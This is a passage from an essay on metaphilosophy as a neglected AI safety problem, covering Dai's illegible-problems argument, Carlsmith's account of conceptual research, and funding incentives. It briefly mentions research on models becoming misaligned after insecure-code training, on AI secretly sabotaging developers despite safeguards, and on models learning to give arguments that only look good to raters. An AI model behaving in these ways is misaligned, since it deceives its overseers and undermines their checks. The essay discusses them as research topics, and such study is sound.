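The betting test helps less with the puzzles about copying and forgetting that Dai went on to study. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters put a woman to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and they erase her memory of the first waking. How confident should she be, on waking, that the coin landed heads? If she can buy a ticket at each waking that pays $1 on heads, she breaks even at a third of a dollar, because she buys twice as many tickets when the coin lands tails. If she can buy only one ticket per toss, she breaks even at half a dollar. Somebody has to decide which bets count before the test gives an answer, and that decision is close to the original question of how confident she should be.

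Dai's experience only partly supports his side. It suggests that people can come up with new philosophical ideas without feedback, but Leahy could accept that and still ask how anyone knows the ideas are right.

### The checks philosophers already use

Philosophers have long tested their theories with counterexamples. Many once thought that knowledge was justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published cases that seemed to refute this, and others soon added more. Suppose you read the time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Your belief is true and you have a good reason for it, but most people would say you don't know the time. Such cases led most philosophers to give up the simple definition without any experiment.

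The philosopher Timothy Williamson (2023) writes in *Heuristics*, a draft chapter of a book on method, that counterexamples "keep theorists honest". But he warns that there are fool's counterexamples just as there is fool's gold, and that first impressions of either can mislead anyone. An assay office can test a doubtful piece of gold, but philosophers have no equally reliable way to test an intuition.

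A commenter on Dai's post defends conceptual analysis, the view that philosophers mainly clarify concepts, and compares thought experiments to experiments and intuitions to observations. Dai asked what to do when people's intuitions conflict, as they do over Newcomb's problem. The commenter replied that most people are drawn to both answers, which suggests a hidden ambiguity. Perhaps taking both boxes is the most useful decision in the situation, while taking one box is what the most useful general decision procedure would recommend. If so, the two camps are answering different questions. Finding this out would be progress, but someone designing an AI system would still have to choose which question it should answer.

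The historical record also understates how often philosophers succeed. Another commenter defines philosophy as the areas that lack agreed criteria of success, and points out that people stop calling an area philosophy once they agree on criteria. This happened to physics and much of logic. A list of philosophical problems therefore omits many of the solved ones. The problems that remain may also be the ones whose answers nobody can find a way to check.

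### Why conceptual research is harder to evaluate

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares fields by how people evaluate work in them. The easiest fields to judge have a number to improve, such as a language model's error in predicting text. In what he calls normal science, evaluators ask fuzzier questions, such as whether an experiment was informative, but they can rely on further data or on formal methods like proof. Evaluators of conceptual research have neither, so they can only think about the work and argue. His main examples of conceptual research are philosophy, futurism and some political debates.

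Carlsmith defines conceptual research by how people evaluate it, not by how much thinking it takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't fit the definition because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. He considers neuroscience and economics intermediate cases. Their disputes are harder to settle because neuroscientists have limited experimental access to the brain and economists often can't run controlled experiments.

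Most empirical safety research, which tests claims through experiments on trained AI models, resembles normal science. In one of Carlsmith's examples, researchers trained language models to write insecure code and found that the models became misaligned. Anyone who doubts the interpretation can change the training data and rerun the experiment, at computer speed and often at modest cost. Carlsmith thinks this gives safety researchers better experimental access than biologists or physicists have. A researcher with a new account of what makes a philosophical argument good has no comparable experiment to run.

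One reader of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* objected that Carlsmith underrates how much normal science depends on conceptual progress. The reader had looked up how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters and found very different numbers. A scientist choosing among them has to think about what each experiment measured, but she can run another experiment if her reasoning is wrong.

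Carlsmith's category includes much of the work that AI safety grew out of. His examples include Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, an early argument that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and a 2018 proposal to have AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. Both had value despite the missing feedback, so a lack of feedback alone does not make work worthless. Some of these ideas, including debate, became testable once better models existed. But we remember the conceptual work that turned out to be useful and forget much of the rest. It is also not obvious what future technology would make a theory of philosophical reasoning testable.

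The importance of conceptual research also doesn't by itself show that metaphilosophy is important. In a later essay, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith still accepts that alignment may require a lot of conceptual research, but he uses "philosophy" to mean a narrower domain. Strategies for deploying a model safely, for example, can be conceptual without being philosophical.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that alignment research contains many "fuzzy tasks", which have no clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. AI systems doing this research could produce convincing safety assessments with serious undetected errors, even if they weren't trying to deceive anyone. More reviewers might not help. Ten reviewers who each miss half of all errors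 would together miss about one in a thousand if their misses were independent, but as many as a single reviewer if they all had the same blind spot.

The lack of feedback makes metaphilosophy more important as well as less tractable. Developers improve AI systems most easily where they can score the output. If philosophical arguments were easy to grade, developers could train on the grades, and there would be less need for metaphilosophers. Dai worries that even if a model had learned to do good philosophy, later training on human ratings could teach it to produce arguments that look good to its users, and that people might not notice.

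### Tests with an answer key

Partial checks are possible, and decision theory is a natural place to start because some of its questions have definite answers. Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues have built a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems for language models. With a test of this kind, researchers can ask a model how accurate the predictor must be before one-boxers win more on average (the correct answer is 50.05 percent), or which choice a particular decision theory recommends. The model's answers show whether it understands the theories and can apply them to unfamiliar cases.

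A model's scores can't show whether it is right to prefer one theory to another. Suppose models with higher scores also took one box more often in Newcomb's problem. One-boxers might count this as evidence for their view, since better reasoners seem to agree with them. But the stronger models might also have read more text by one-boxers, or their developers might have rewarded cooperative answers. Two-boxers already deny that one-boxers' larger winnings show one-boxing to be rational, and they would not find this correlation any more convincing.

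Carlsmith proposes experiments that would test methods of evaluation instead of the models' opinions. Analytic philosophers often agree about whether an argument is new or an objection is forceful, even when they disagree about the big questions, so experimenters could use their agreement on these narrow questions as a partial answer key. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who overlook them, and see whether those people do better with AI assistance. Carlsmith reports no results for these proposals.

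Even an imperfect check could make a long argument more reliable. Suppose a reviewer examines the earlier 20-step argument in blocks of five steps, always passing sound blocks and catching half of the faulty ones. If the writer redoes each rejected block until it passes, the chance that the finished argument is sound rises from 36 to 58 percent. If AI assistance helps the reviewer catch 80 percent of the faulty blocks, the chance rises to about 80 percent.

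Those gains depend on real errors resembling the planted ones. Experimenters can plant only mistakes they know how to recognise, such as an ambiguous word or a premise that doesn't support the conclusion. But the most important errors in philosophy may be assumptions that everyone involved, including the experimenters, finds obvious. An AI assistant could catch every planted error and still miss all of these.

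Another approach would be to test models on the history of philosophy. Carlsmith suggests training models only on data from before some date and testing whether they can forecast later events. Philosophers could similarly train a model on text written before 1963 and ask it what is wrong with defining knowledge as justified true belief. A model that produced Gettier's objection on its own would have made a philosophical discovery that we can recognise. The experiment would be expensive, old text might be too scarce to train a capable model, and the test could cover only questions that philosophers have settled.

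An AI Impacts essay argues that the lack of a workable definition of philosophy is the main obstacle both to expanding research on philosophy and wisdom and to automating it. The essay proposes that a central part of philosophical thinking is finding assumptions that divide some area of reality into parts that people can study separately. Researchers could test a proposed division by trying to work on one part without constantly having to solve problems in the others. This account might explain how philosophers started new sciences, but it is harder to see how it would apply to Newcomb's problem.

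### How much tractability is lost

Whether missing feedback makes metaphilosophy a poor choice depends on how much it lowers tractability. In the earlier comparison, a new researcher in a field of 5 solved about 90 times as much of the problem as one in a field of 500, given equal tractability. If the only effect of missing feedback were to reduce the chance of success from near certainty to 36 percent, the advantage would fall to about 32 times. If each step of an unchecked argument had a 95 percent chance of being correct, the argument would need about 88 steps to cancel the advantage entirely.

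This calculation overstates the value of metaphilosophy because it counts a correct answer at full value even if nobody can tell that it is correct. Suppose people would let an AI system act on a theory of philosophical reasoning only if they were 90 percent confident in it. If each step is 95 percent likely to be right, no unchecked argument longer than two steps would meet that threshold. Even a correct 20-step theory would be nearly useless in practice unless a reviewer could catch about nine in ten of the faulty blocks.

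An informed person who cared only about impact would therefore have good reason not to spend a career alone on a long, unchecked theory of philosophy. Leahy's objection is evidence that such work really has low value. The objection is much weaker against short arguments with modest conclusions. For example, nobody needs to settle whether people survive as copies of their brains to warn buyers that philosophers disagree about it. The objection also doesn't count against developing ways to check philosophical work, since researchers can measure whether a method helps people find planted errors.

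Dai based his guess of several decades on fields such as meta-ethics and the philosophy of mathematics, which also lack experiments to settle disputes, so the guess already allows for much of the difficulty. A good way to check answers could shorten the work, but researchers would have to develop it on questions with known answers and then trust it on questions without them. Deciding when that trust is reasonable is itself a metaphilosophical problem.

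Leahy told Dai that metaphilosophy, policy and institution-building are closely linked, and that they would be tractable if the leading AI companies weren't moving so fast. He thought a few more years or decades would allow real progress. In Dai's place, he would start by building a company or institution, partly to test himself against reality.

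## Progress that is hard to show to others

Someone who follows Leahy's advice and builds a company can show investors its revenue. A philosopher who has made progress may have nothing comparable to show, even if she has good reason to think she is right. This problem is separate from the lack of feedback. A number theorist can check every line of her new proof, but if only three other people can follow it, she can't show a funder that it is correct. Conversely, a good speaker can convince an audience of a claim that nobody can test.

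One of the four people Dai describes in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* has a specific idea for making AI systems philosophically competent and is pretty sure it will work, but has been too busy to publish or discuss it. A commenter asked Dai to get even a one-paragraph summary or rough notes. Another asked how anyone would know if somebody had quietly made progress on metaphilosophy, and guessed that we would find out only if the solution worked on a large scale.

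In many subjects outsiders get around this by taking an expert's word. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) argues that philosophers can reasonably rely on one another's testimony within a research programme, and that research communities can answer big questions despite disagreement. It considers individual philosophers less reliable, since each is rather unlikely to be in the right camp. Metaphilosophy in AI safety has at most about a dozen people and no established research programme, so few colleagues could vouch for a result and outsiders have no consensus to rely on.

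### Dai's argument about visible problems

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025), Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and government policymakers can see or understand it, and illegible if it is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, though he grants that this is a spectrum. His examples of legible problems include stopping a model from helping terrorists build biological weapons. A developer that knew its model did this would hesitate to release it, but few leaders would delay a release because nobody understands what makes a philosophical argument good.

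Dai concludes from this distinction that, for someone trying to prevent an existential catastrophe, work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value, much like work that makes AI more capable. Leaders are unlikely to deploy a powerful AI, or to let others deploy it, while problems they can see remain unsolved. Solving those problems faster therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the hidden ones. Work on hidden problems doesn't have this drawback. Making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait for a solution to that one too.

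In a hypothetical example, a company will deploy a powerful AI as soon as researchers solve a visible problem, which will take them ten years. Researchers also have a 5 percent chance each year of solving a hidden problem, and the future goes well only if they have solved both problems by deployment. The chance that they solve both in time is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 percent. If extra researchers solve the visible problem in eight years, the chance falls to 34 percent. If someone instead gets the company to see the hidden problem, it will wait for both solutions, and the future is almost certain to go well.

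Dai had made a similar point in 2023, when campaigners were trying to gain time by warning about deceptive AI. He told Leahy that the sooner someone solved that problem, the less time would remain to address dangers from human error and misuse. Leahy didn't see why a real solution would be bad, since aligned systems could help people do science and stabilise society, although he agreed that a dangerous period of misuse would follow. Dai worked out the general version of his point after he heard that Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. The news made him feel bad, which puzzled him because he had often said he wanted more philosophers in AI safety. He decided that he really wanted philosophers to work on the illegible problems.

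The argument could also explain why metaphilosophy is neglected. Dai expects problems that leaders can't see to be hard for researchers and funders to see as well, so few people work on them. Funders and employers also tend to reward visible output, which worsens the neglect. If this is the cause, researchers are scarce because the problem's importance is hard to see, and someone who does see it would not stay away for that reason.

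Dai thinks explaining a hidden problem is more valuable than attacking it directly, because developers are unlikely to use a solution to a problem they don't recognise. If developers would adopt only one in ten solutions to hidden problems but every solution to a visible one, the ninetyfold advantage of joining a field of 5 would fall to about ninefold. The work would still be worth doing, but the researcher would have good reason to spend much of her time explaining the problem.

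### The missing examples

Dai's post originally gave no examples of illegible problems. He explained that most readers would either not understand an example or dismiss it as not a real problem, which would distract from the general point. Many readers asked for examples anyway, and one wrote that their cynical side saw only "navel-gazers" who thought navel-gazing was essential.

Dai responded with a list of the problems he has tried to make more legible over the years, including probability theory, decision theory, metaphilosophy and metaethics (the study of what moral claims mean and whether any are true). He also lists flaws in particular proposals for aligning AI, and human weaknesses that AI could make worse, such as the tendency to be corrupted by power. He puts the need for AI philosophical competence under strategy, along with the problem of illegible problems itself. Dai says some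 of these have become more legible, perhaps partly because of his efforts.

Seeing all the problems in one place made Dai feel somewhat hopeless about explaining every one to the people who matter, even with the greatest plausible effort. He thinks the main weakness of his approach is that he reaches few people outside LessWrong, the forum where he publishes. He hopes that future AI advisers might explain the problems to leaders, but they would need philosophical competence to do it well, and that competence is itself one of the neglected problems. The notes to Forethought's 2026 interview with Dai still describe illegible problems as crucial issues that almost nobody is thinking about.

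Dai thinks it might be more effective to convince leaders of the general point that there are probably important problems neither they nor their advisers can see. They would then know that solving all the visible problems is not enough to make deployment safe. This requires much less philosophy of them. But a leader who accepted the point would have no obvious way to tell when deployment was safe, and a competitor who didn't would have no reason to wait.

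A commenter on the list doubted that explanations would help at all. The commenter argued that AI companies build what the market rewards and wouldn't take a finished solution to metaphilosophy even if someone gave them one. Dai said he was very worried about this too.

The reader who complained about navel-gazing had also asked for useful evidence, namely alignment problems that once looked obscure and are now obviously important. Dai's list provides some, but an advocate's list isn't a fair sample. To estimate how often obscure problems turn out to matter, we would also have to count those that seemed deep and came to nothing. The same reader suspected that people had neglected many such problems for good reason.

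Another commenter, who had given up a lot of income to work on illegible problems, asked how anyone could tell which people in such areas were doing worthwhile work and which were wasting their time. Leaders and funders would see no importance in metaphilosophy if it were important but illegible, or if it were simply unimportant. Dai's distinction can explain why a valuable problem is neglected, but we need other reasons to think that metaphilosophy is valuable.

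### Whether leaders would wait

Several replies to *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* reject the first step of its argument, which is that decision-makers will hold AI back if they can see unsolved alignment problems. One commenter, who calls this the "halt assumption", observed that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot Grok called itself MechaHitler. Another expected competition to push companies into deploying a system even if someone had clearly shown them a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. A third answered similar doubts by saying that the models of the time weren't very dangerous. If so, how companies released them is weak evidence of what they would do with a system they thought could kill everyone.

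Dai answered that the argument could apply only to problems that are likely to hold up deployment. The argument remains valid with that restriction, but it's unclear how many such problems exist. If there are none, work on visible problems doesn't bring deployment closer, but making metaphilosophy visible wouldn't delay it either.

To add this uncertainty to the example, let *h* be the probability that leaders wait for solutions to the problems they can see. Suppose that otherwise they deploy in year eight, regardless of what remains unsolved.

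| What the extra effort achieves | Chance that the future goes well |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 × *h* |
| Researchers solve the visible problem by year eight | 0.34 |
| Leaders come to see the hidden problem | *h* |

Extra work on the visible problem does harm only if *h* is above about 84 percent. Making the hidden problem visible is the better use of the effort if *h* is above 34 percent, or above 48 percent if the attempt has only an even chance of success. With these numbers, someone without much faith in leaders can still agree with Dai that hidden problems deserve more attention, but only someone very confident that leaders will wait should conclude that ordinary safety work is harmful.

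Carlsmith's move to Anthropic is a case where the harm might not occur. One commenter thought it extremely unlikely that Anthropic would slow down because of a mediocre model spec, the document that describes how its AI should behave. If Carlsmith improved that document, the company would deploy a better system on the same schedule.

Another commenter distrusted the form of the argument, which advises against doing something good because others will respond badly. Dai replied that the usual argument against making AI more capable has the same form, because a more capable system does harm only if someone deploys it before it is safe or fails to secure it. The commenter was more worried that researchers often make hidden problems worse while solving visible ones. The commenter's example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings and which Dai fears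 could make a model worse at philosophy.

### Problems that become visible in time

Empirical safety researchers may also see themselves as working on hidden problems. One commenter pointed to a 2023 talk by Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, who imagines a company close to deploying a transformative AI. He asks what technical research he could do now that would improve the company's alignment plan at that point. The commenter took him to be looking for problems that companies don't yet see but will see by the time they deploy. On this reading, Shlegeris and Dai agree that people should work on what others are missing, but disagree about which problems leaders will notice on their own.

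Some AI problems do become obvious as the technology spreads. The commenter mentions the release of ChatGPT and reports of psychosis linked to chatbots. Another commenter thinks the best time to work on a problem is often just after it becomes legible, because researchers can then demonstrate it in experiments. Dai had compared legible and illegible problems of equal tractability. This commenter argues that in practice problems become more tractable as they become more legible, although more people are then working on them.

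Philosophical errors may not become visible in this way. In the brain-copying case, every customer could have died without any incident to alarm anyone. A leader who waited for evidence of harm before funding philosophers might never fund them.

Another reply is that AI companies will solve philosophical problems for profit, because problems that block useful AI also block revenue. The same commenter thinks we may not need general solutions, since one tailored to our universe will often do. The profit argument is plausible where a philosophical mistake makes a product fail. A trading system that could never question its starting assumptions would lose money if they were badly wrong, and its developer would try to fix it. But a company that sells brain copies could make just as much money by persuading customers that they will survive as by finding out whether they will.

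If the commenter is right about the first kind of problem, an informed person would leave it to the companies, because they will solve it anyway. Her work would add the most value on errors that customers and investors don't notice.

She might still begin with work whose progress others can see. According to Dai's summary, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that aligning current models can be a prerequisite for work on less legible problems, because it builds knowledge and skills. Tests of whether AI assistance helps people find planted mistakes in philosophical arguments could play a similar role for metaphilosophy. Dai replied by asking whether there are still less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

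### Too little for others to join

Metaphilosophy may have few researchers partly because Dai gave others little to join. A commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* wondered whether more people would join if he had more concrete progress to show. The commenter argued that anyone who wants to start a field is responsible for building it, and that the best way is to show that its problems are tractable as well as interesting. They thought Dai would have gathered at least a small following if he had published regular updates between the ages of 35 and 45.

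The commenter saw no effort from Dai comparable to those behind three groups that had grown. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, built the rationality community, whose members try to reason better, through a long series of essays, fan fiction and spin-off organisations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute drew people into agent foundations with papers and posts that showed slow but legible progress. It published most of them itself, so it had less to offer people who wanted academic recognition. Alignment teams at the large AI companies pay well, publish in peer-reviewed journals and often improve products that people use.

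By the commenter's own account, though, the rationality community has few results to show. It attracted a large following without producing geniuses who can solve quantum gravity in a month. If a community can grow that much with so few results, the lack of one around metaphilosophy is weak evidence about whether the problem is tractable. Metaphilosophy may only have lacked an organiser. Other commenters suggested ways to find people. One had succeeded with regular retreats and advised Dai to find someone to run them. Another proposed simpler explanations for a wider audience, or even a million words of collaborative fiction.

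Dai may also have published little because the problem is hard. He said he wasn't making much progress, so he had few results to publish. In decision theory, he had a concrete proposal that other people took up and debated. He could have published his failed attempts at metaphilosophy, and newcomers would at least have learned what not to try first. Still, a lack of results from one person working mostly alone is only mild evidence against the work.

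### No agreed definition of success

In his essay on operationalising philosophy, published by AI Impacts, Thane Ruthenis emphasises the lack of definitions more than the lack of publicity. Without definitions, he argues, nobody has clear guidelines for doing philosophy well or for judging whether an attempt has succeeded.

He describes how a field grows once someone has removed this obstacle. Researchers separate one area from everything else, so newcomers can specialise in it without mastering the rest. As practical uses become clear, funding arrives and attracts more people. His example is from interpretability, where researchers divided a one-layer transformer, a very simple version of the network behind modern language models, into two kinds of circuit. One kind determines which earlier words the model attends to, and the other determines what information it takes from them. Finding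 this division took unusual insight, but people who couldn't have found it themselves can now study each circuit separately.

Ruthenis thinks metaphilosophy could grow in the same way. With a good account of philosophical reasoning, experienced researchers could train others in a standard way and hand over parts of a project. They could also measure whether the project was succeeding, which would help them convince funders.

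However, metaphilosophers are largely trying to find a robust account of good philosophical reasoning. If the field can grow only after somebody finds one, a small group will have to do so first. Missing definitions are therefore a better explanation for metaphilosophy having fewer than 500 researchers than for it having fewer than 30. Agent foundations attracted its first researchers even though, as Ruthenis says, they still disagree about which concepts to build on. His essay won a prize in a competition on automating wisdom and philosophy, so at least one funder was willing to pay for early work without an agreed definition.

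A funder who cared only about impact would still have reason to hesitate. Suppose she can reliably pick the good applicants in a crowded field, but only one in ten metaphilosophy applicants would do useful work and she can't tell which one. She would have to pay ten people to get one useful researcher, which would reduce a ninetyfold advantage to ninefold. If developers also adopted only one in ten of the solutions, as in the earlier example, the advantage would disappear. Both figures are invented, but they show how illegibility could make the research a poor investment even if the problem is important. A partial definition of success would help. If the funder could test how well applicants find known mistakes in philosophical arguments, and half of those who passed went on to do useful work, she would have to pay only two people for each useful researcher.

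## Funders, employers and careers

Few people can spend years on a problem unless someone pays them, and most funders and employers want to see results before they continue paying. That could leave a subject with almost no researchers even if everyone agreed it was important.

Suppose researchers in two fields depend on two-year grants and need a result to renew each one. Those who run experiments on AI models have an 80 percent chance of getting a result during each grant. Metaphilosophers have a 10 percent chance each year, or 19 percent over two years. If 1,000 people start in each field, about 512 experimenters will earn a third renewal, compared with about seven metaphilosophers. The number of metaphilosophers left would be the same even if their results were a hundred times as valuable. With ten-year grants, 65 percent of the metaphilosophers would have a result by the first renewal.

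Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, has described this pressure in his own work. In an online discussion in October 2025, Dai questioned whether Ord should be analysing how AI systems improve with more computing power. Dai thought many people without philosophical training could do that research, whereas very few trained philosophers worry about AI risk. Ord replied that he divides his research time about evenly between essays on that subject and more philosophical work on the long-run future. He said that progress is much easier to show on the essays, that more people ask for them, and that his job requires some "legible research" that a fair number of others find useful. He suspects that the philosophical work is generally more important, and that demand isn't a very good guide to importance.

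Ord's employer still leaves him half his research time for philosophy, and he had other reasons for writing the essays. He is far more effective when he has a definite approach to a problem, and readers' objections to one essay often lead him to the next. He was also puzzled that nobody had published the same results before him, which suggests that checkable work doesn't always attract many researchers.

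### What the large calls ask for

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered about $40 million for technical work over five months. The funder, since renamed Coefficient Giving, listed 21 research areas. It starred the eight it most wanted to support and said it would set a high bar for three others. The starred areas all concern the behaviour or inner workings of language models. One covers tests of whether AI systems could secretly sabotage their developers despite safeguards.

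The 21 areas in Open Philanthropy's (2025) guide do not include metaphilosophy. The nearest is conceptual clarity about the risks from powerful AI, a dagger topic that includes foundational research on agency and intelligence. Open Philanthropy asks applicants for that research to have a strong record of progress in philosophically challenging domains, and prefers proposals that connect with experiments. Another dagger topic covers entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems. Applicants there have to argue that their central problems are tractable and offer some real-world feedback. They can also ask for a planning grant of three or six months to develop a proposal, which might suit someone trying to turn metaphilosophy into a research programme.

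Funders' preference for experiments dates back to at least 2022. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) records an earlier round of $16.6 million for projects that worked with large neural networks. In its *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*, Schmidt Sciences invites technical research on understanding, predicting and controlling the risks from frontier systems. Grants last one to three years and can exceed $5 million.

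The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has funded a wider range of research. It said on the Alignment Forum that it had deliberately chosen areas that the safety community underrates. According to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the resulting fund reached £27 million, and UK AISI chose 60 projects from more than 800 applications. The winners came from mathematics, economics, cognitive science and other fields. They included economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could help control AI systems, so even quite theoretical projects could win funding.

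A metaphilosopher would have had more trouble with the fund's scope. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* asks how to prevent AI systems from taking actions that threaten collective security, or how to design systems that don't attempt them. In the brain-copying case, the system carries out its users' wishes and attempts nothing they would call an attack. An applicant could argue that mass death caused by a philosophical mistake threatens collective security, but she would have to persuade reviewers who were also judging feasibility and actionability.

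She would then depend on the fund continuing. UK AISI at first expected to reopen applications in summer 2026, but now says in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme is unlikely that year, although it expects to run other academic grants. Someone who has spent two years studying the nature of philosophical argument has fewer job options when funding ends than a machine-learning researcher, who can usually find work in industry.

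### The nearest thing with money

The best current match for metaphilosophy is Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on forecasting and reasoning. The funder planned to give $8 million to $10 million for proposals received until the end of January 2026, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $1 million for projects of six months to two years. One part of the programme, on AI for sound reasoning, covered tools that analyse arguments and research on how well models reason about their own reasoning.

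The funder's reason for paying for this resembles the case for metaphilosophy. The funder expects AI companies to fix glaring errors on their own but to leave many subtler errors and biases that don't hurt sales. These could still make models unreliable advisers on important decisions.

Some of the tests it suggests would also work on questions without an answer key. In one, researchers ask a model to justify an answer, change the factor it cited, and see whether the answer changes. For example, a model's stated reason for taking one box in Newcomb's problem might be the predictor's accuracy. The researchers could then make the predictor no better than a coin toss, so that taking both boxes earns $1,000 more on average. If the model still takes one box, accuracy wasn't its real reason, or at least not its only one.

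Such a test can expose a false explanation without settling who is right about Newcomb's problem. A researcher could therefore get paid to study AI philosophical competence, but probably not to look for a full account of good philosophical reasoning. Coefficient Giving was less confident about the reasoning projects than about the programme's other half, forecasting, where events eventually show who was right, and it expected to fund more forecasting projects.

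### The funders' side

Open Philanthropy says it sets a high bar for agency research because the topic has had an intellectual appeal "out of proportion to its tractability" and because the funder may lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from misguided ones. It gives the same warning about designing more transparent language models, which is engineering, so the high bar does not simply reflect a prejudice against philosophy.

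If the first reason is true, it would deter an informed funder who cared only about impact. Grantmakers see many proposals and learn what became of the ones they funded, so their opinion deserves some weight. But they were judging research on agency, and extending their verdict to metaphilosophy requires a further argument. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Leahy makes a similar complaint about philosophy in general. He thinks philosophy can absorb clever young people forever, or until their funding runs out.

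The second reason concerns the funder's own staff. Suppose 100 people propose metaphilosophy projects at $200,000 each, and five of the projects would produce something useful. Funding them all costs $20 million, or $4 million per useful project. Suppose instead that the funder pays a reviewer $200,000, and the reviewer approves four of the five useful projects and rejects four-fifths of the others. The funder then supports 23 projects for $4.6 million. Including the reviewer's pay, each useful project costs $1.2 million.

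On these invented numbers, the lack of expertise more than triples the price of a useful project, and appointing one expert reviewer would fix this. But a reviewer who chose no better than chance would save no money, and it is doubtful whether anyone can pick good metaphilosophy with 80 percent accuracy. Analytic philosophers' agreement about which objections are forceful, which Carlsmith hopes to use in experiments, might help a reviewer get closer to that accuracy.

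Gaps in expertise also tend to persist. Open Philanthropy says that its 21 areas are biased towards those its evaluators know and are not meant to be the objectively most important. MATS, a fellowship that trains AI safety researchers, has a stream in which fellows help Coefficient Giving's technical grantmakers. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, fellows may assess proposals or write a section of a future call for proposals, which usually involves reading a large literature and consulting many outside experts. But metaphilosophy in AI safety has a small literature and perhaps a dozen experts. A fellow could still make the case for it, because the stream also includes reporting on possible new areas and pitching neglected work to potential grantees.

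Some grantmakers now look for neglected work themselves. Coefficient Giving closed its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance in January 2026 and moved staff from that call towards finding and filling critical gaps. This helps subjects that have nobody to write a proposal, if someone on the staff can recognise the gap.

### What other sciences show

Economists have studied how reviewers treat unusual proposals, whether longer funding helps, and how much money it takes to change what scientists work on. Their evidence comes mainly from medicine and biology.

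In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan, Lakhani and Riedl randomly assigned 150 medical research proposals to 142 expert reviewers, each of whom scored 15 without knowing who had written them. The researchers measured novelty by how unusual each proposal's combination of subject terms was. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals, which supports the idea that a strange new subject would struggle. They also gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. If the same is true in philosophy, hiring a metaphilosopher to judge metaphilosophy might lower the scores. The experiment doesn't show that the reviewers were mistaken, since nobody carried out all 150 projects to see which succeeded.

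The best-known evidence on grant length is *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), in which Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared two ways of funding biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute funds scientists for five years at a time, is lenient at the first review, and phases out support gradually for those who fail a review. Grants from the US National Institutes of Health are usually shorter and pay for a particular project. The economists compared how the output of 73 Hughes investigators and nearly 400 scientists with similar early careers changed after the Hughes appointments. They estimate that an appointment increased a scientist's published papers by 39 percent and their papers among the most cited 1 percent by 96 percent. Hughes investigators also published more papers that did worse than anything they had written before, as one would expect if they took more risks.

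This is good evidence that patient funding helps outstanding scientists do more original work, but it is less useful for deciding whom to fund in a field where almost nobody has a track record. The Hughes investigators had already proved themselves on shorter grants, and their long-term projects still produced experiments that other biologists could repeat. A philosopher funded for ten years might make a breakthrough or might be confidently wrong the whole time, and the funder might not be able to tell which.

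Money can also draw in people who work on something else, but it can take a lot of it. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Myers used targeted funding calls from the National Institutes of Health to estimate how much money it takes to get scientists to move away from their earlier research. Even a small change of topic took a substantial amount, though the calls may also attract scientists who are productive enough to more than repay the extra cost. Moving from interpretability to metaphilosophy is a much bigger step than moving from one disease to a related one, so a funder would do best to start with people who are already close to the subject, such as philosophers who follow AI safety.

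### Philosophers at AI companies

Ord estimates that there are about 50 such philosophers. He thinks the other 99 percent of the profession have never heard of these problems and wouldn't change direction if they had, because persuading someone to change their life's work usually takes hours of conversation.

Some of the 50 have moved to AI companies. When Dai asked Ord why so few philosophers worked on alignment, the only one he could name was Amanda Askell, who works on the character of Anthropic's model Claude. Another participant, a philosopher who now works on AI safety full-time, knew of at least a few more at Anthropic. Carlsmith has since joined them. At Google DeepMind, the philosopher Iason Gabriel has written about which values AI systems should follow and about the ethics of AI assistants.

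Most philosophical work at AI companies serves a product. A company has to decide how its model will respond when a user asks whether eating meat is wrong, and a philosopher can help it decide well. Explaining what would make one answer better than another is closer to metaphilosophy, and the company can ship the model without that explanation. But anyone who writes instructions for handling disputed moral questions needs some view of what good reasoning about them looks like, and might persuade an employer that improving that view is worth a few months' work.

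Ord thinks AI researchers don't particularly want this kind of philosophy, and wouldn't use it in deploying a system unless the author also met the right people and convinced them to take it seriously. The philosopher who had moved into AI safety gave a similar reason for choosing other work after seriously considering Dai's problems. A serious answer to any one of them would probably take a book, the philosopher said, and it is very hard to get people to read one. The philosopher also thought the problems were close to intractable.

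Dai is alarmed that companies align AI systems without professional philosophers, which he compares to building a particle collider with engineers and no physicists. He suggests an employer might disagree because of bioethics, where philosophers have a say and Dai thinks the results have been poor. For example, during the COVID pandemic, officials ruled out vaccine trials that would have deliberately infected volunteers. A company that shares this opinion of bioethics may expect philosophers to slow it down without improving its decisions. Dai thinks this would be a reason to say loudly that society isn't ready for advanced AI, and wouldn't excuse researchers who rely on their own amateur philosophy.

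### Academic careers

Universities employ most of the people who could do this work, and have incentives of their own. The commenter on Dai's 2023 post who had followed a path like his into graduate school said that philosophers on the job market gain by sounding sure of themselves and defending their views dogmatically. The commenter also described one professor's cynical theory that authors should leave interesting flaws in their papers unmentioned. On this theory, a reviewer who spots a flaw sees an easy paper to write in reply and so has a reason to recommend publication, and the reply gives the author a citation.

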